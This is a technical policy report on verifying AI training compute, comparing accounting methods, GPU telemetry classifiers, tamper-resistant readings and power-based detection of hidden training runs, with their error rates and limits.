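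Cloud providers generally can't use the architecture-based method because they don't know how many parameters a tenant's model has or how many tokens it is trained on. A regulator with access to both the developer's figures and the provider's records could use each method to check the other. For example, a developer might declare a dense model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens, which implies 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, while the bill shows 10,000 H100s rented for 90 days. The declared model would account for only 16% of the cluster's peak capacity over that period. At 40% utilization, training it would have taken about 39% of the rented time, so the regulator could ask how the developer used the other 61%.

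A gap between the cloud provider's total and the developer's may have a legitimate explanation. The guidelines let developers leave model evaluations, exploratory research, recomputation, and the training of helper models that score another model's answers out of their totals. A cloud provider would see most of this as ordinary use of the chips, so its total should normally be higher, and no fixed percentage separates a normal gap from a suspicious one. The exclusions also don't mention steps repeated after a crash, so two careful developers might count them differently.

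### Counting data that a model generates for itself

Older estimates of training compute mostly covered models that learned from existing text. In reinforcement learning, a model can generate much of its own training data. For example, it attempts a mathematics problem many times, a grading program scores the answers, and the training software adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, so counting only the compute used to adjust the weights can leave out most of the total.

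Consider a dense model with 100 billion parameters that makes 64 attempts at a problem, each 10,000 tokens long, and then trains on the best eight. Generation takes about two operations per parameter per token and training about six:

Generation: 2 × 10¹¹ × 640,000 ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

Training: 6 × 10¹¹ × 80,000 ≈ 0.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

Generation accounts for almost three-quarters of the total, so a developer who entered only the tokens used for training into the architecture-based formula would report just over a quarter of the compute.

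The European Commission takes the broader view when it assesses whether a model poses systemic risk, the category to which the 10²⁵ threshold applies. Developers must count the compute used to generate synthetic training data that isn't publicly accessible, including data they discard, so if they generate 100 samples and keep the best ten, all 100 count. The same reasoning seems to cover all 64 attempts in the example. For models below the systemic-risk category, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to changing the model's parameters, which might exclude the compute used to generate the attempts.

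The main argument for counting the compute used to generate training data is that the attempts improve the model, including the failed ones, which a developer has to generate to find the successes. If this compute didn't count, a developer could train a more capable model and stay below the threshold by shifting more of its training budget to generation. The Commission's rule still has gaps. It exempts the generation of publicly accessible data, because such data may be impossible to distinguish from other public text. It also exempts the training of a model that grades the attempts, but doesn't specify whether running that model counts. It probably does, because the general rule is to include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities.

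A cloud provider will have difficulty distinguishing a customer that is generating training data from one that is serving paying users, because both involve the same kind of computation. Generation may also run at much lower utilization than training. If the chips in the example achieved 10% utilization while generating and 40% while training, their average over the whole process would be about 13%. A provider that assumed 40% throughout would overestimate the compute by a factor of three.

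*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) suggests making cloud providers track inference as well. They would report a customer whose inference exceeded the model's training compute by a set amount, unless the customer was trusted or had authorization. This could flag a developer who used a lot of compute to generate data, but it could also flag the developer of any successful chatbot. A dense model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. If its users generated a trillion tokens a day, inference would use as much compute as training within a month.

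The list of trusted customers would therefore have to be long, and the provider would need to know which model each customer not on the list was running and how much compute was used to train it. According to the proposal itself, this is more intrusive than watching for large training runs, because the provider has to learn something about what the compute is for.

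## Telling training from other workloads

A cloud provider can't tell from a bill whether a customer trained a model or served a chatbot. With workload classification, the provider tries to infer this from measurements such as power draw and memory use, without reading the customer's code or data. In 2024 Heim and colleagues thought this would probably work for large-scale pre-training and inference, but the experiments they relied on mostly addressed other tasks. Researchers have since tested directly whether training can be told apart from inference, though only on small machines.

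### What training does that inference doesn't

Training repeats the same step many thousands of times. Each step has a forward pass, which makes predictions, and a backward pass, which takes about twice as many operations. Chips that hold copies of the model then synchronize, and software called the optimizer adjusts the model's weights.

Inference needs only the forward pass, so it has no weight update. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that the weight update helps most in recognizing training. They expect memory speed to limit this phase, so the chip mostly moves data instead of calculating and its power draw dips briefly. Using five-second recordings of the current drawn by a single H200, they distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models they had not used to build the classifier.

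A language model can process a user's whole prompt at once, which keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy, but it then produces its answer one token at a time. The survey *LLM Inference Serving* (2024) explains that memory bandwidth is the main limit at this second stage, because the chip must read all the model's parameters for every token. Demand for inference also rises and falls with the number of users, while a training run can keep its chips at a fairly constant level of use for weeks.

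Training and inference also differ in how a whole cluster draws power. Chips working on one training run go through each step together, so their power draw peaks at the same time. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) describes POLCA, a study of cloud data centers that measured how much spare power capacity each kind of workload left. Training left only about 3% because of its synchronized peaks, while inference left about 21%, even though individual inference servers also had high peaks.

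### From readings to a decision

The classifier built by Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, shows how a provider could turn these differences into a decision:

1. Once a second, software reads nine counters from each GPU. They cover core and memory activity, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data sent and received over the link to the rest of the node.
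2. The software cuts the readings into windows. A 30-second window contains 270 numbers, and a new window starts every 15 seconds.
3. It summarizes each window in 166 features. Most are simple statistics, such as the average and the spread of each counter. Others measure how closely the readings resemble those from a few seconds earlier, which helps to detect the rhythm of training steps.
4. A first model estimates whether the window shows AI work. If so, a second estimates whether it shows training. Both are random forests, collections of decision trees that each apply a series of yes-or-no tests to the features and vote for a label.
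5. The second model produces a probability of training, and the software flags the window if the probability exceeds a chosen threshold.

The first classifier uses all the features, because heavy memory use and high power help distinguish AI from other work. For the second, Rahman and Tajdari removed absolute levels such as average power. Those levels depend on the chip and the AI model, so a classifier that relied on them might learn to recognize particular machines instead of training workloads.

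The threshold for flagging a workload is a policy choice. A regulator looking for secret training might set it low and accept more false alarms, while a provider that wants to keep its customers would prefer a higher one. In either case, someone still has to investigate the flags, because no one can tell from a probability of 0.9 what the customer was doing.

Heim and colleagues proposed a process for building a baseline that staff can compare a workload's measurements with. The provider first lists the hardware configurations it offers that could train a frontier model efficiently. The list could be short, since providers tend to specialize. The provider then runs known workloads on each configuration, records the measurements, and uses them to set simple thresholds or build a classifier. Providers with similar hardware could pool their measurements.

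When a customer asks for one of these configurations, the provider verifies the customer's identity and asks what it plans to run. The software then checks this declaration against the measurements. Staff investigate further where useful, especially if the classifier's confidence is low, and could look at the network records or ask the customer for an explanation. A company that carries out the training run it declared doesn't need to explain anything, so staff can concentrate on workloads that don't match their declarations.

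### The evidence from MIT

The best-known result available in 2024 came from the MIT Supercloud, a research computing cluster. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) published recordings of 3,430 labeled jobs on NVIDIA V100 GPUs. The jobs covered ten families of neural networks for images, text and graphs. Each recording included seven measurements per GPU, among them power, temperature and memory use. Their best classifier identified the type of network with about 93% accuracy from one minute of each recording.

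Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, raised this to more than 95% by using the whole recording. They divided each recording into 100 or 1,000 slices and calculated the average or spread of the readings in each. The first minute of a job had been a poor guide for Tang and colleagues, possibly because jobs start by loading and preparing data in much the same way whatever the network.

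Every job in the labeled collection was a training job, so the 95% figure measures how well a classifier can tell one kind of neural network from another and doesn't show how well it can tell training from inference. The figure may also be somewhat high, because Weiss and colleagues appear to have divided the recordings at random between building and testing the classifier. A job on several GPUs produced a recording for each, so nearly identical recordings of the same job could have been used for both.

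Heim and colleagues also warned that researchers in this field had used few hardware configurations and had mostly generated their own workloads, with more uniform software and data than a provider would encounter. The MIT result made it plausible that hardware measurements reveal the kind of workload, but a provider couldn't assume its own error rate would be the same.

### Testing training against everything else

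Rahman and Tajdari collected data for determining whether a GPU is being used for training, which is what a regulator would want to know. They made 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, totaling about 117 GPU-hours. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were something else, such as scientific simulation, video processing, cryptocurrency mining or an idle GPU. They disguised the work in 421 of the training runs.

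The classifier labeled 98.2% of the windows correctly. Its recall, the share of training windows it detected, was 98.9%, and it wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other windows. Rahman and Tajdari kept all the windows from each run on the same side when they divided the data, which avoids the near-copy problem in the MIT test. But another run of the same program could still be on the other side. In a separate test without disguises, they held out whole workloads, and average accuracy was 97.6%.

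The classifier also worked on unfamiliar hardware. When all the data from one GPU model was held out of training, accuracy on that model was above 99% in every case. A provider might therefore not need to build a new classifier each time NVIDIA releases a chip. This test is easier than it sounds, though, because the classifier had already seen many of the same workloads running on the other eight models.

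Disguises reduced the detection rate. It averaged 95.2% against strategies absent from the data used to build the classifier, or 92.2% when Rahman and Tajdari included strategies designed with knowledge of the classifier's internal workings. Those strategies were the hardest to detect, at 43–87%, but the rate rose to 100% once Rahman and Tajdari added examples of them to the data. A provider would need to keep updating its classifier, and could expect it to detect new disguises less reliably than familiar ones.

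Rahman and Tajdari argue that energy use limits how well customers can disguise training. Training takes about three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens because of the backward pass. The physics is sound, but the argument is less useful to a provider, who doesn't know how many tokens the customer processed. A chip running inference on three times as many tokens could use the same energy as one running training, so the classifier still has to rely on how the readings change over time.

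All these rates also assume accurate counters, although a tenant who controls the driver may be able to falsify them.

### Why most flags could be wrong

A false-positive rate of 3% sounds low, but its effect depends on how common training is among the cases the provider checks. If *p* is the share of cases that are training, then:

Share of flags that are correct = 0.989*p* ÷ [0.989*p* + 0.0306(1 − *p*)]

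The table applies this to 10,000 cases.

| Share of cases that are training | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 306 | 3% |
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 303 | 25% |
| 1 in 10 | 989 | 275 | 78% |
| 1 in 5 | 1,978 | 245 | 89% |

The classifier is equally good in every row, but if only one case in 1,000 is training, nearly all its flags are wrong because there are so many other cases to misclassify. Rahman and Tajdari report that 97.4% of flags were correct in their test, but about 62% of their runs were training. Overall accuracy is even less informative when training is rare, since a program that never flagged anything would be right 99.9% of the time in the first row.

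#### Checking only large clusters

A provider can improve these odds by ignoring small customers. Someone who rents one GPU can't train a frontier model, while training is a common reason for renting thousands of GPUs on a fast network. Suppose a provider has 100 rentals of that size and 20 of them are used for training. At the same error rates, it would flag about 20 training rentals and two or three others, so about 89% of its flags would be correct.

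The classifier is less useful for finding customers who lie. Suppose 19 of the 20 training customers say they are training and one claims to be serving a chatbot. Among the 81 customers who didn't declare training, the provider would expect to flag the liar and two or three honest companies, so about 29% of those flags would be correct. Staff can investigate three or four companies, so the classifier would still help them decide whom to question. But a provider that automatically reported every flagged customer in this group to the government would accuse more honest customers than dishonest ones.

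#### Watching for longer

A provider can also reduce false alarms by waiting for more evidence. If errors in successive windows were independent, each flag would multiply the odds of training by 0.989 ÷ 0.0306, or about 32. The probability of training would rise from one in 1,000 to 3% after one flag, 51% after two and 97% after three, so the provider could be fairly sure within a minute or two.

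Successive windows aren't independent, however. With a 30-second window starting every 15 seconds, neighboring windows share half their readings, so whatever causes an error in one is likely to cause an error in the next. Spacing the windows further apart would fix only the overlap. A workload that isn't training but resembles it at noon will probably still resemble it at three o'clock, because the customer is running the same software.

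A false-positive rate of 3.06% could come from occasional errors spread evenly across all honest jobs, or from 3.06% of honest jobs that the classifier always gets wrong. In the first case, each GPU would produce about 176 false flags a day, but they would be scattered, and a provider could ignore anything short of a long series. In the second, waiting for a longer series wouldn't help the customers affected. The truth is probably somewhere in between. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier was almost as accurate with 5-second windows (98.15%) as with 30-second ones (98.21%), which suggests that many of the errors come from the workloads and not from brief fluctuations in the readings.

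Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a detector that used an external sensor on one H200 running a small model. An alarm required the detector to flag three of five consecutive windows. There was one alarm in 8.8 hours of honest, declared work, too few to estimate a rate. But if every accelerator raised alarms at that frequency, a cluster of 10,000 would produce about 27,000 a day, and the provider would have to combine them by job before anyone looked at them.

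In the same experiments, Kimpson's detector compared new measurements with recordings of the work a customer had declared. When he left prompt processing out of the recordings, the detector flagged every window of it, although it was a declared workload. Measuring more windows or more chips would have repeated the error. The remedy was better recordings, but a provider would probably discover that it needed them only after its staff had investigated the alarms.

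### Detection in working data centers

Detecting cryptocurrency mining is a similar task, since miners on rented or hijacked machines may also want to hide what they are running. Rahman and Tajdari cite a 2019 study by Gangwal and colleagues that used processor counters and similar classifiers to find covert mining. Gangwal and colleagues expected that miners could avoid detection by changing their workload but would lose some profit, much as a disguised training run takes longer. Rahman and Tajdari's own data include 36 mining runs, which the classifier had to separate from AI work.

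These are research tests, so they don't establish how well providers catch miners in practice. Mining is also probably easier to police than training. It repeats a known calculation, whereas training methods keep changing. When an intruder mines on a hijacked account, the customer pays the bill and so has good reason to help the provider find the cause. A customer who is secretly training a model wants to hide it. Wrongly suspecting a customer of mining may also lead only to a phone call, while wrongly reporting one for illegal training could start a government investigation.

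Some data centers already sort workloads for other reasons. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (2025) describes a method that labels production jobs by whether calculation or memory speed limits them. For each reading, the method compares the number of operations per byte of data moved with the ratio the chip can sustain, then combines the results for the whole job. The labels would help an operator match jobs to hardware, but they wouldn't identify training.

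Rahman and Tajdari tested how well operations per byte alone could distinguish training from other workloads. They ran 286 configurations on an H100, none of them training and almost all of them inference, and 101 fell within the range typical of training. Processing long prompts at full precision came very close to training on this measure. They chose the configurations to find difficult cases, so the 35% overlap isn't an estimate of the rate among ordinary customers. The overlap explains why they relied on changes over time.

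The POLCA measurements are closer to a commercial use of the distinction between training and inference. Inference leaves more spare power capacity, so a provider can connect more servers to the same supply if it briefly slows some of them when demand peaks. POLCA estimates that this could increase the capacity of inference clusters by about 30%, which gives providers a financial reason to know which clusters are running inference. But a mistake here would only reduce performance somewhat, without leading to an accusation against anyone, and the provider may already know a cluster's purpose because it set the cluster up.

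Jiang and colleagues' network method is the strongest production example for large clusters, but its success on a platform built for training doesn't show how often it would mistake inference customers' workloads for training.

### From eight GPUs to a frontier cluster

Rahman and Tajdari's largest machines were single servers with eight GPUs, while Llama 3's training run used 16,384 GPUs. The largest models Rahman and Tajdari could train had 70 billion parameters. All the communication they measured stayed inside one server, whereas in a frontier run much of the communication crosses the network between servers.

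Large training runs are likely to be easier to recognize. Training was harder to disguise on several GPUs than on one, with detection rates of at least 99.6% even for unfamiliar strategies. Rahman and Tajdari attribute this to the extra traffic between chips, and expect training across many nodes to remain distinctive for the same reason. A provider can also observe that traffic at its own switches, without using the tenant's driver.

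Large training and inference clusters should also be organized differently. A chatbot service with 10,000 GPUs can run many separate copies of its model, each on a small group of chips, and the copies don't need to exchange weight updates. A training run on the same GPUs has to synchronize all of them. Jiang and colleagues' grouping method should therefore find one very large group in the training run and many small ones in the chatbot service, though they didn't test it on an inference service. Shared storage or other traffic between the copies could make the groups harder to tell apart.

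The false-positive rate is much harder to carry over to large clusters. Rahman and Tajdari say they did not test inference for many simultaneous users or large data-processing jobs, which are legitimate workloads that might occupy a large cluster. Their 3.06% comes from a mixture of smaller tasks, and the rate for a real chatbot service could be much lower or much higher. The calculations above for 100 large rentals use 3.06% because it is the best published figure, but it was not measured at that scale.

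Frontier developers also write much of their own software, whereas Rahman and Tajdari used a standard framework, PyTorch. They tested only NVIDIA GPUs, so a provider that rents out Google's TPUs or another company's chips would have to collect new data. Heim and colleagues warn that, even on the same hardware, the signs of training depend on the model's architecture and the training algorithm, both of which change. A provider could keep its classifier current by regularly recording training runs that customers had declared, if those customers agreed.

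Getting data from real frontier runs is probably the main obstacle. Few companies carry out such runs, and they have little reason to share detailed measurements with a provider that may compete with them. A provider could simulate a large run on its own hardware, but taking 10,000 accelerators out of service for a day would cost $480,000 in lost rent, assuming $2 per accelerator-hour. A large provider could afford this occasionally, but not for every combination of model, software and chip.

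### Reinforcement learning and mixed workloads

The distinction between training and inference is also becoming a less useful guide to what a customer is doing. During reinforcement learning, a model generates attempts through ordinary inference. A classifier that labels this computation as inference is correct, even though the customer is running it to train the model.

In the earlier example of a model that makes 64 attempts at each problem, generation accounts for almost three-quarters of the operations. If the hardware runs at 10% utilization while generating and 40% while training, generation takes up about 91% of the time. A provider that labeled the job by what it did most of the time would call it inference, even though the customer had done nothing to disguise it.

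A provider could instead look for any regular series of training windows, however small their share. That would catch the example, but isolated false flags would matter more. The rule would work less well if the developer put generation and weight updates on separate machines. Most of the cluster would then look like an inference service, while a smaller group of chips did the training. The provider would have to notice that the smaller group kept sending new weights to the larger one to recognize them as one job. None of the experiments described here tested this.

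Legitimate services can also mix training and inference. *LLM Inference Serving* describes FlexLLM, a system that answers users' requests and fine-tunes models in the same processing cycle to make better use of the hardware. Flagging this as training would be correct, but it wouldn't mean that anyone was building a frontier model. FlexLLM's fine-tuning adjusts only a small number of parameters, and a provider would need to estimate the size of the fine-tuning workload before deciding whether it mattered.

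Heavy inference can be mistaken for training. A service that reads long documents and returns short answers spends most of its time processing prompts, which is the kind of inference closest to training in Rahman and Tajdari's test of operations per byte. Its chip utilization could also stay high and steady all day if it worked through a queue of documents instead of waiting for users. It would still lack a backward pass and weight updates, so a classifier that detected those phases should distinguish it from training better than one that looked for high utilization.

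Heim and colleagues placed reinforcement learning in a stage after pre-training that they called enhancement, and expected scale to help distinguish the two stages. That works if enhancement remains much smaller than pre-training. If a developer uses as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, a provider that looks only for the steady pattern of pre-training could miss half of the model's training compute. A provider that subtracted everything its classifier labeled as inference would also leave out the compute used to generate training data, which the European Commission counts. It would need the customer's declaration to know which inference served users and which produced training data.

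## Measurements that customers and operators cannot falsify

Workload classification depends on true readings. Rahman and Tajdari, for example, reached 98.2% accuracy using nine counters reported by the chip's own driver. How far a checker can trust such readings depends on who controls the machine and whom that party might want to mislead.

### Tenants and operators

Rahman and Tajdari distinguish two kinds of evader. A cloud tenant rents machines and wants to mislead the provider. By their definition, the tenant controls its own programs but not the host operating system, the hypervisor or the hardware. A hardware operator runs the data center, controls all of its software and wants to mislead an outside regulator. The provider is responsible for checking tenants, but it may also be the operator that the regulator inspects.

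| Reading | Provider checking a tenant | Regulator checking an operator |
|---|---|---|
| Driver counters on a managed service | Trustworthy, because the provider runs the driver | Not trustworthy without protected hardware |
| Driver counters on bare metal or a passed-through GPU | Only as trustworthy as the tenant | Not trustworthy without protected hardware |
| Management controllers, switches and the provider's power meters | Trustworthy if the provider keeps sole control of them | Not trustworthy, because the operator controls them |
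| Sensors that the regulator owns | Rarely necessary | Trustworthy if the regulator can secure them |

The definition of a tenant fits managed services much better than bare metal, but even on bare metal the provider can rely on its own power and network measurements.

A regulator checking the provider has no such advantage. The provider owns the switches, the meters and the billing system, and it may have reason to protect a customer that pays hundreds of millions of dollars, or to hide its own training. The regulator therefore needs chips whose readings the provider can't change, or its own sensors.

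### Protecting the chip's own telemetry

Built-in counters are attractive because no one has to install anything. According to Rahman and Tajdari, every NVIDIA GPU since the Pascal generation has the nine counters they used, and reading them doesn't measurably slow the workload. To make these counters reliable against an operator, they call for three protections:

- A tamper-resistant reading path. The monitoring program has to get each value from a source that other software on the machine can't alter, such as protected firmware on the GPU.
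- Signed transmission with protection against replay. The chip signs its readings with a key built into the hardware, so the regulator can check that nobody changed them on the way. The regulator also sends a fresh random number for the chip to include in the signed message, which distinguishes a new reading from an old recording.
- Verified monitoring software. The machine proves through attestation that it started the approved monitoring program and classifier, without modifications.

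A system with only one or two of these would leave a gap. For example, a signature shows which chip sent a reading and that the reading arrived unchanged, but the signature is still valid if the reading was already false when the chip signed it.

Current products contain parts of this design. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues) notes that GPU makers already sign their firmware and that Intel, AMD and NVIDIA offer attestation tools. These tools verify software and isolation, but don't record how much of a GPU anyone used. Monfared and colleagues say that NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode provides some basic sealing of telemetry, but that even the H100 has no sealed log of its use and that privileged software on the host can forge or reset its counters.

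*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) states more categorically that tamper-resistant reading paths and attested monitoring firmware do not yet exist. Signing and attestation are established techniques that engineers could adapt for monitoring. The reading path is harder to build because it would need new firmware or hardware from the chipmaker.

Until then, a regulator could compare a chip's reported power with an outside measurement. Rahman and Tajdari did this on a desktop computer, using a smart plug to check the reported power for 49 workloads. However, this comparison tests the accuracy of only one of the nine counters.

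### Timing a chip's answers

A regulator could also give the chip a problem and time the answer. Monfared and colleagues designed such tests for the hardest case, in which the regulator trusts neither the host computer nor the GPU. Their memory test on an H100 works as follows:

1. The verifier places 60 GB of random data in the GPU's memory.
2. At an unpredictable moment, it sends the GPU a set of fresh random numbers.
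3. The GPU combines these numbers with scattered pieces of the stored data and returns a result. Memory speed limits this calculation, so the answer comes quickly only if the data are still in the GPU's own memory.
4. The verifier checks both the answer and the response time.

When the test data were in the host's main memory instead of the GPU's, the answer took over 350 milliseconds longer. The delay also appeared when the GPU was running a 72-billion-parameter language model, because the model and the test data didn't both fit in the GPU's memory. A fast, correct answer is therefore evidence that no large model is occupying the GPU.

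The other three tests measure competition for the chip's processing units. They are a search that thousands of GPU threads can share, a chain of calculations that the GPU must do in order, and a large matrix multiplication. Monfared and colleagues ran them on a T4, an older and smaller GPU, or on an H100, while language models were generating text. The tests generally took longer when larger models were running.

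All the competing workloads were inference, so the experiments don't show whether the tests can distinguish training from inference. A slow answer means only that another workload was using the chip. Monfared and colleagues also set no formal thresholds and report no false-positive or false-negative rates, which a regulator would need before acting on a result.

The tests also place a heavy burden on honest customers. The three processing tests run continuously, use extra power and slow the customer's work. The memory test uses little power, but on an H100 with 80 GB of memory it would leave the customer only 20 GB. It seems better suited to chips that an operator has declared idle, where the memory is free and any work competing for it would violate the declaration.

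### A current probe on one accelerator

In September 2026 Gargiulo and Kulp published the experiment that reached 97% accuracy with an external sensor. They clamped a Rogowski probe, a coil that detects changes in current, around the auxiliary power cables of one NVIDIA H200. The probe does not depend on the driver or on any software on the GPU. It took about 10 million readings a second, whereas Rahman and Tajdari read their counters once a second.

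They recorded 930 ordinary traces, each five seconds long:

| Type of work | What ran | Traces |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 17 language models, each in three training configurations | 510 |
| Inference | The same 17 models | 170 |
| Non-AI work | 25 workloads, including sorting, copying data, Fourier transforms and an idle GPU | 250 |

The models had between 4 billion and 21 billion parameters. From each trace, the software calculated 30 features, mostly describing how the signal's power was spread across frequencies. None depended on the absolute size of the current, so the classifier couldn't just label high power draw as training. It first separated AI from non-AI work and then training from inference.

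Gargiulo and Kulp tested the classifier on models they hadn't used to build it. It was right 97% of the time, compared with 55% for a program that always answered "training". But the inference traces covered only the processing of whole prompts, not the token-by-token generation that produces a chatbot's answers. Each trace also recorded a single workload running in a loop, and a busy cloud server would produce messier traces.

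They then recorded 680 traces of training disguised in four ways. They tested each disguise against a classifier that had examples of the other three but not of that one. The classifier detected at least 99% of the training for three of the disguises and 48% to 88% for the fourth. Adding a rule that checks for the weight update raised detection of the fourth to at least 98%. Because they set the rule's threshold to cause no false alarms on the ordinary recordings, its false-alarm rate on new workloads is less certain. Across the four models for which they report the slowdown, the disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

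#### From one H200 to others

These recordings all came from a single H200. Other H200s may differ slightly, and other chip designs may differ a great deal. Gargiulo and Kulp find it encouraging that counter-based classifiers transfer between GPU models, but they didn't test transfer with the probe.

Kimpson partly tested this by applying two of their published classifiers to his own recordings from an H200 hosted by the same company, although he used a much smaller model and a lower sampling rate. The classifier built from ordinary traces wrongly flagged 2.4% of prompt processing, but detected none of the training in one of the disguised runs. The version built with disguised examples detected all the training in that run, but wrongly flagged every window of prompt processing. A regulator using either classifier could not have known beforehand which error to expect. The 97% accuracy may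 therefore depend on details of the recording setup as well as on the chip.

Kimpson's own detector avoids some of this problem because it compares readings with recordings of declared work, so it doesn't have to recognize training. It flagged at least 99.9% of windows containing disguised training. It also detected all 188 short episodes of training that he mixed into declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds.

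An alarm from this detector means only that the chip is running undeclared work, which may not be training. The detector was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared non-AI work. After an alarm, the regulator would have to ask the operator for an explanation, much as nuclear inspectors follow up an anomaly before alleging a violation.

The recordings of declared work also have to cover more than one day. In a rough check, Kimpson found that relying on about four minutes of recordings from one day caused the detector to falsely flag 29% of the same kind of inference on other days. He recommends that the regulator supervise the recordings, spread them over several sessions, and regularly test the detector with work known to be training. A cloud provider whose customers change their software every week would need to keep making new recordings, and nobody has measured how much work this would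 take.

### Estimating hidden computation from energy

A regulator might also want to know whether a declared inference service leaves room for a large amount of hidden computation. Kimpson and colleagues asked how far an energy reading could answer this. They divide the energy a chip uses into three parts:

E = r₁C₁ + r₂C₂ + E₀

Here C₁ is the number of declared operations, C₂ the number of undeclared ones, r₁ and r₂ the average energy per operation of each kind, and E₀ the overhead, such as the energy the chip uses when idle. The regulator can measure E and knows C₁ if it has verified the declaration, but three quantities remain unknown.

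On NVIDIA A100 chips, declared 16-bit operations used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules each, depending on the workload, so 10²⁰ operations take between 31 and 61 kilowatt-hours. A regulator who knows only the declared number of operations cannot tell whether a reading of 61 kilowatt-hours came from declared work at the upper rate or from less energy-intensive declared work plus undeclared work.

Kimpson and colleagues calculate that, in the worst case, the reading can't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's capacity for the declared type of arithmetic. The figure can exceed one because some other types of arithmetic run faster. It's deliberately cautious because it assumes that every uncertainty favors the operator at once. In an experiment, they showed that hidden work equal to at least 0.41 times the chip's capacity could go unnoticed, so the limit is weak in practice too.

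The estimate improves if the regulator can rerun the declared work on its own hardware and measure the energy it needs. The worst case then falls to 0.34, or to 0.059 with further assumptions about the hidden work and the overhead. But the regulator would have to know what clock speed the operator's chips ran at, because energy per operation depends on it. Kimpson and colleagues know of no method that a regulator could deploy today to observe clock speed, and without one the worst case stays at about one.

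These measurements came from the A100's built-in energy counter rather than an outside meter, which would add its own errors. A total energy reading is therefore a poor way to limit hidden computation. Changes in power over time are better evidence of what kind of work is running.

### Detecting training in a whole facility's power

A probe on every accelerator would be expensive, so a regulator might prefer a meter on the building's supply cable. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) studied whether such a meter could detect a large training run. They looked for the drop in the facility's power at each training step, about once a second, when the chips stop calculating to exchange results.

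#### The model of mixed loads

The researchers had no recordings from a real facility, so they tested the detector on power traces generated from a model. In these traces, one large workload takes 90% of the peak power available for AI work, four small training runs share 5%, and four fine-tuning jobs share the other 5%. The regulator has to tell whether the large workload is training or inference. The small jobs are present in both cases.

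Kimpson and colleagues took their model of training from earlier research on the stability of power grids. Its parameters are based on published measurements, including a drop in power of about 30% while the chips communicate. They let the rhythm of the power draw drift, because slow chips, heat and network congestion change the length of a training step. They built the inference model themselves from published descriptions of how chatbot services schedule requests. In that model, power draw fluctuates strongly but has no steady rhythm. The false-alarm rates depend heavily on the inference model, which they didn't compare with real power traces.

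The detector divides five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second sections and calculates how strong each frequency is in each section. It then searches for the strongest path that links one frequency per section and changes only gradually from one section to the next. A training run produces a strong path even if its rhythm drifts, while inference produces scattered peaks that don't connect well.

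#### When detection succeeds

With a 1% false-alarm rate per five-minute window, the detector found at least 96% of undisguised training runs, however much the rhythm drifted. A simpler test that looks for one fixed frequency found 98% of runs when the rhythm did not drift, but only 23% when it drifted moderately.

To capture a cycle of about a second, the meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. When readings came only once a second, detection fell to 33%, and with one reading every two seconds the detector was no better than guessing. A meter that filters out fast changes before recording them would need about 3.4 readings a second. Many inexpensive meters could probably meet this requirement, but a monthly electricity bill or a log of one-minute averages would be useless.

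Kimpson and colleagues reduced the main training run's share of the building's load to as little as 20%, with other workloads making up the rest, and the detector still found every run. If each accelerator takes 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of networking and cooling, 20% of a 100-megawatt facility is about 14,000 accelerators, somewhat fewer than the 16,384 used to train Llama 3.

The detector treats small training runs as normal activity. Each one in the study's model takes 1.25% of the peak power, or about 900 accelerators in the same building. The study doesn't establish where between 1.25% and 20% a run becomes detectable. A frontier run that fills most of a building would stand out, but one that shares a very large site with many other tenants might not.

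#### Disguised runs and false alarms

Kimpson and colleagues also simulated eight kinds of disguise at different strengths, for a total of 46 combinations. The detector found at least 95% of runs in 43 of them. The most effective disguise they found, a variant outside this set, hid 73% of five-minute windows. The detector still caught 87% of these runs by combining evidence from a whole day, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per day. Longer observation wouldn't have helped detect most of the remaining 13%.

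Combining windows also keeps the number of false alarms manageable. A day contains 288 five-minute windows, so testing each one separately with a 1% error rate would produce about three false alarms a day at every honest facility.

Kimpson and colleagues ran some of the disguises on a real A100 to measure how much extra compute hiding requires. In training experiments with a 30-million-parameter model, the most effective disguise required 93% more compute to reach the same model quality, and another required 267% more. The overhead could be quite different for a frontier model. If the 93% overhead held, a training run that should cost $100 million would cost nearly $200 million, and the extra computation would create more power data for the regulator to examine.

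The detector responds to any steady rhythm. Some scientific programs produce a similar one, a chip's own power management can too, and servers that process documents in large batches may as well. The detector also can't tell a permitted training run from a forbidden one, which matters in a cloud data center where some tenants are nearly always training. It would be most useful at a site whose operator has declared that the site runs only inference.

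### Choosing where to measure

The table compares the possible positions for a cluster of 10,000 accelerators, assuming 40 to a rack. None of these studies tested a rack meter, so that row is an inference from the chip and facility results.

| Position | What the regulator must trust | Detail | Intrusion | Installation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in chip counters | The chip, its firmware and the monitoring software | Several kinds of reading for each accelerator | No physical access, but a continuous record of each chip's activity | None for today's counters; new firmware or hardware for protected ones |
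| External probe at the chip | The probe and its physical security | Very fast current readings for each accelerator | Access to the inside of every monitored server | Up to 10,000 probes |
| Rack meter | The meter and an accurate record of what it supplies | Combined power of about 40 accelerators | Access to the racks | About 250 meters |
| Facility meter | The meter and a complete map of the site's power supply | Combined power of all tenants | Access to the electrical equipment only | One or a few meters |

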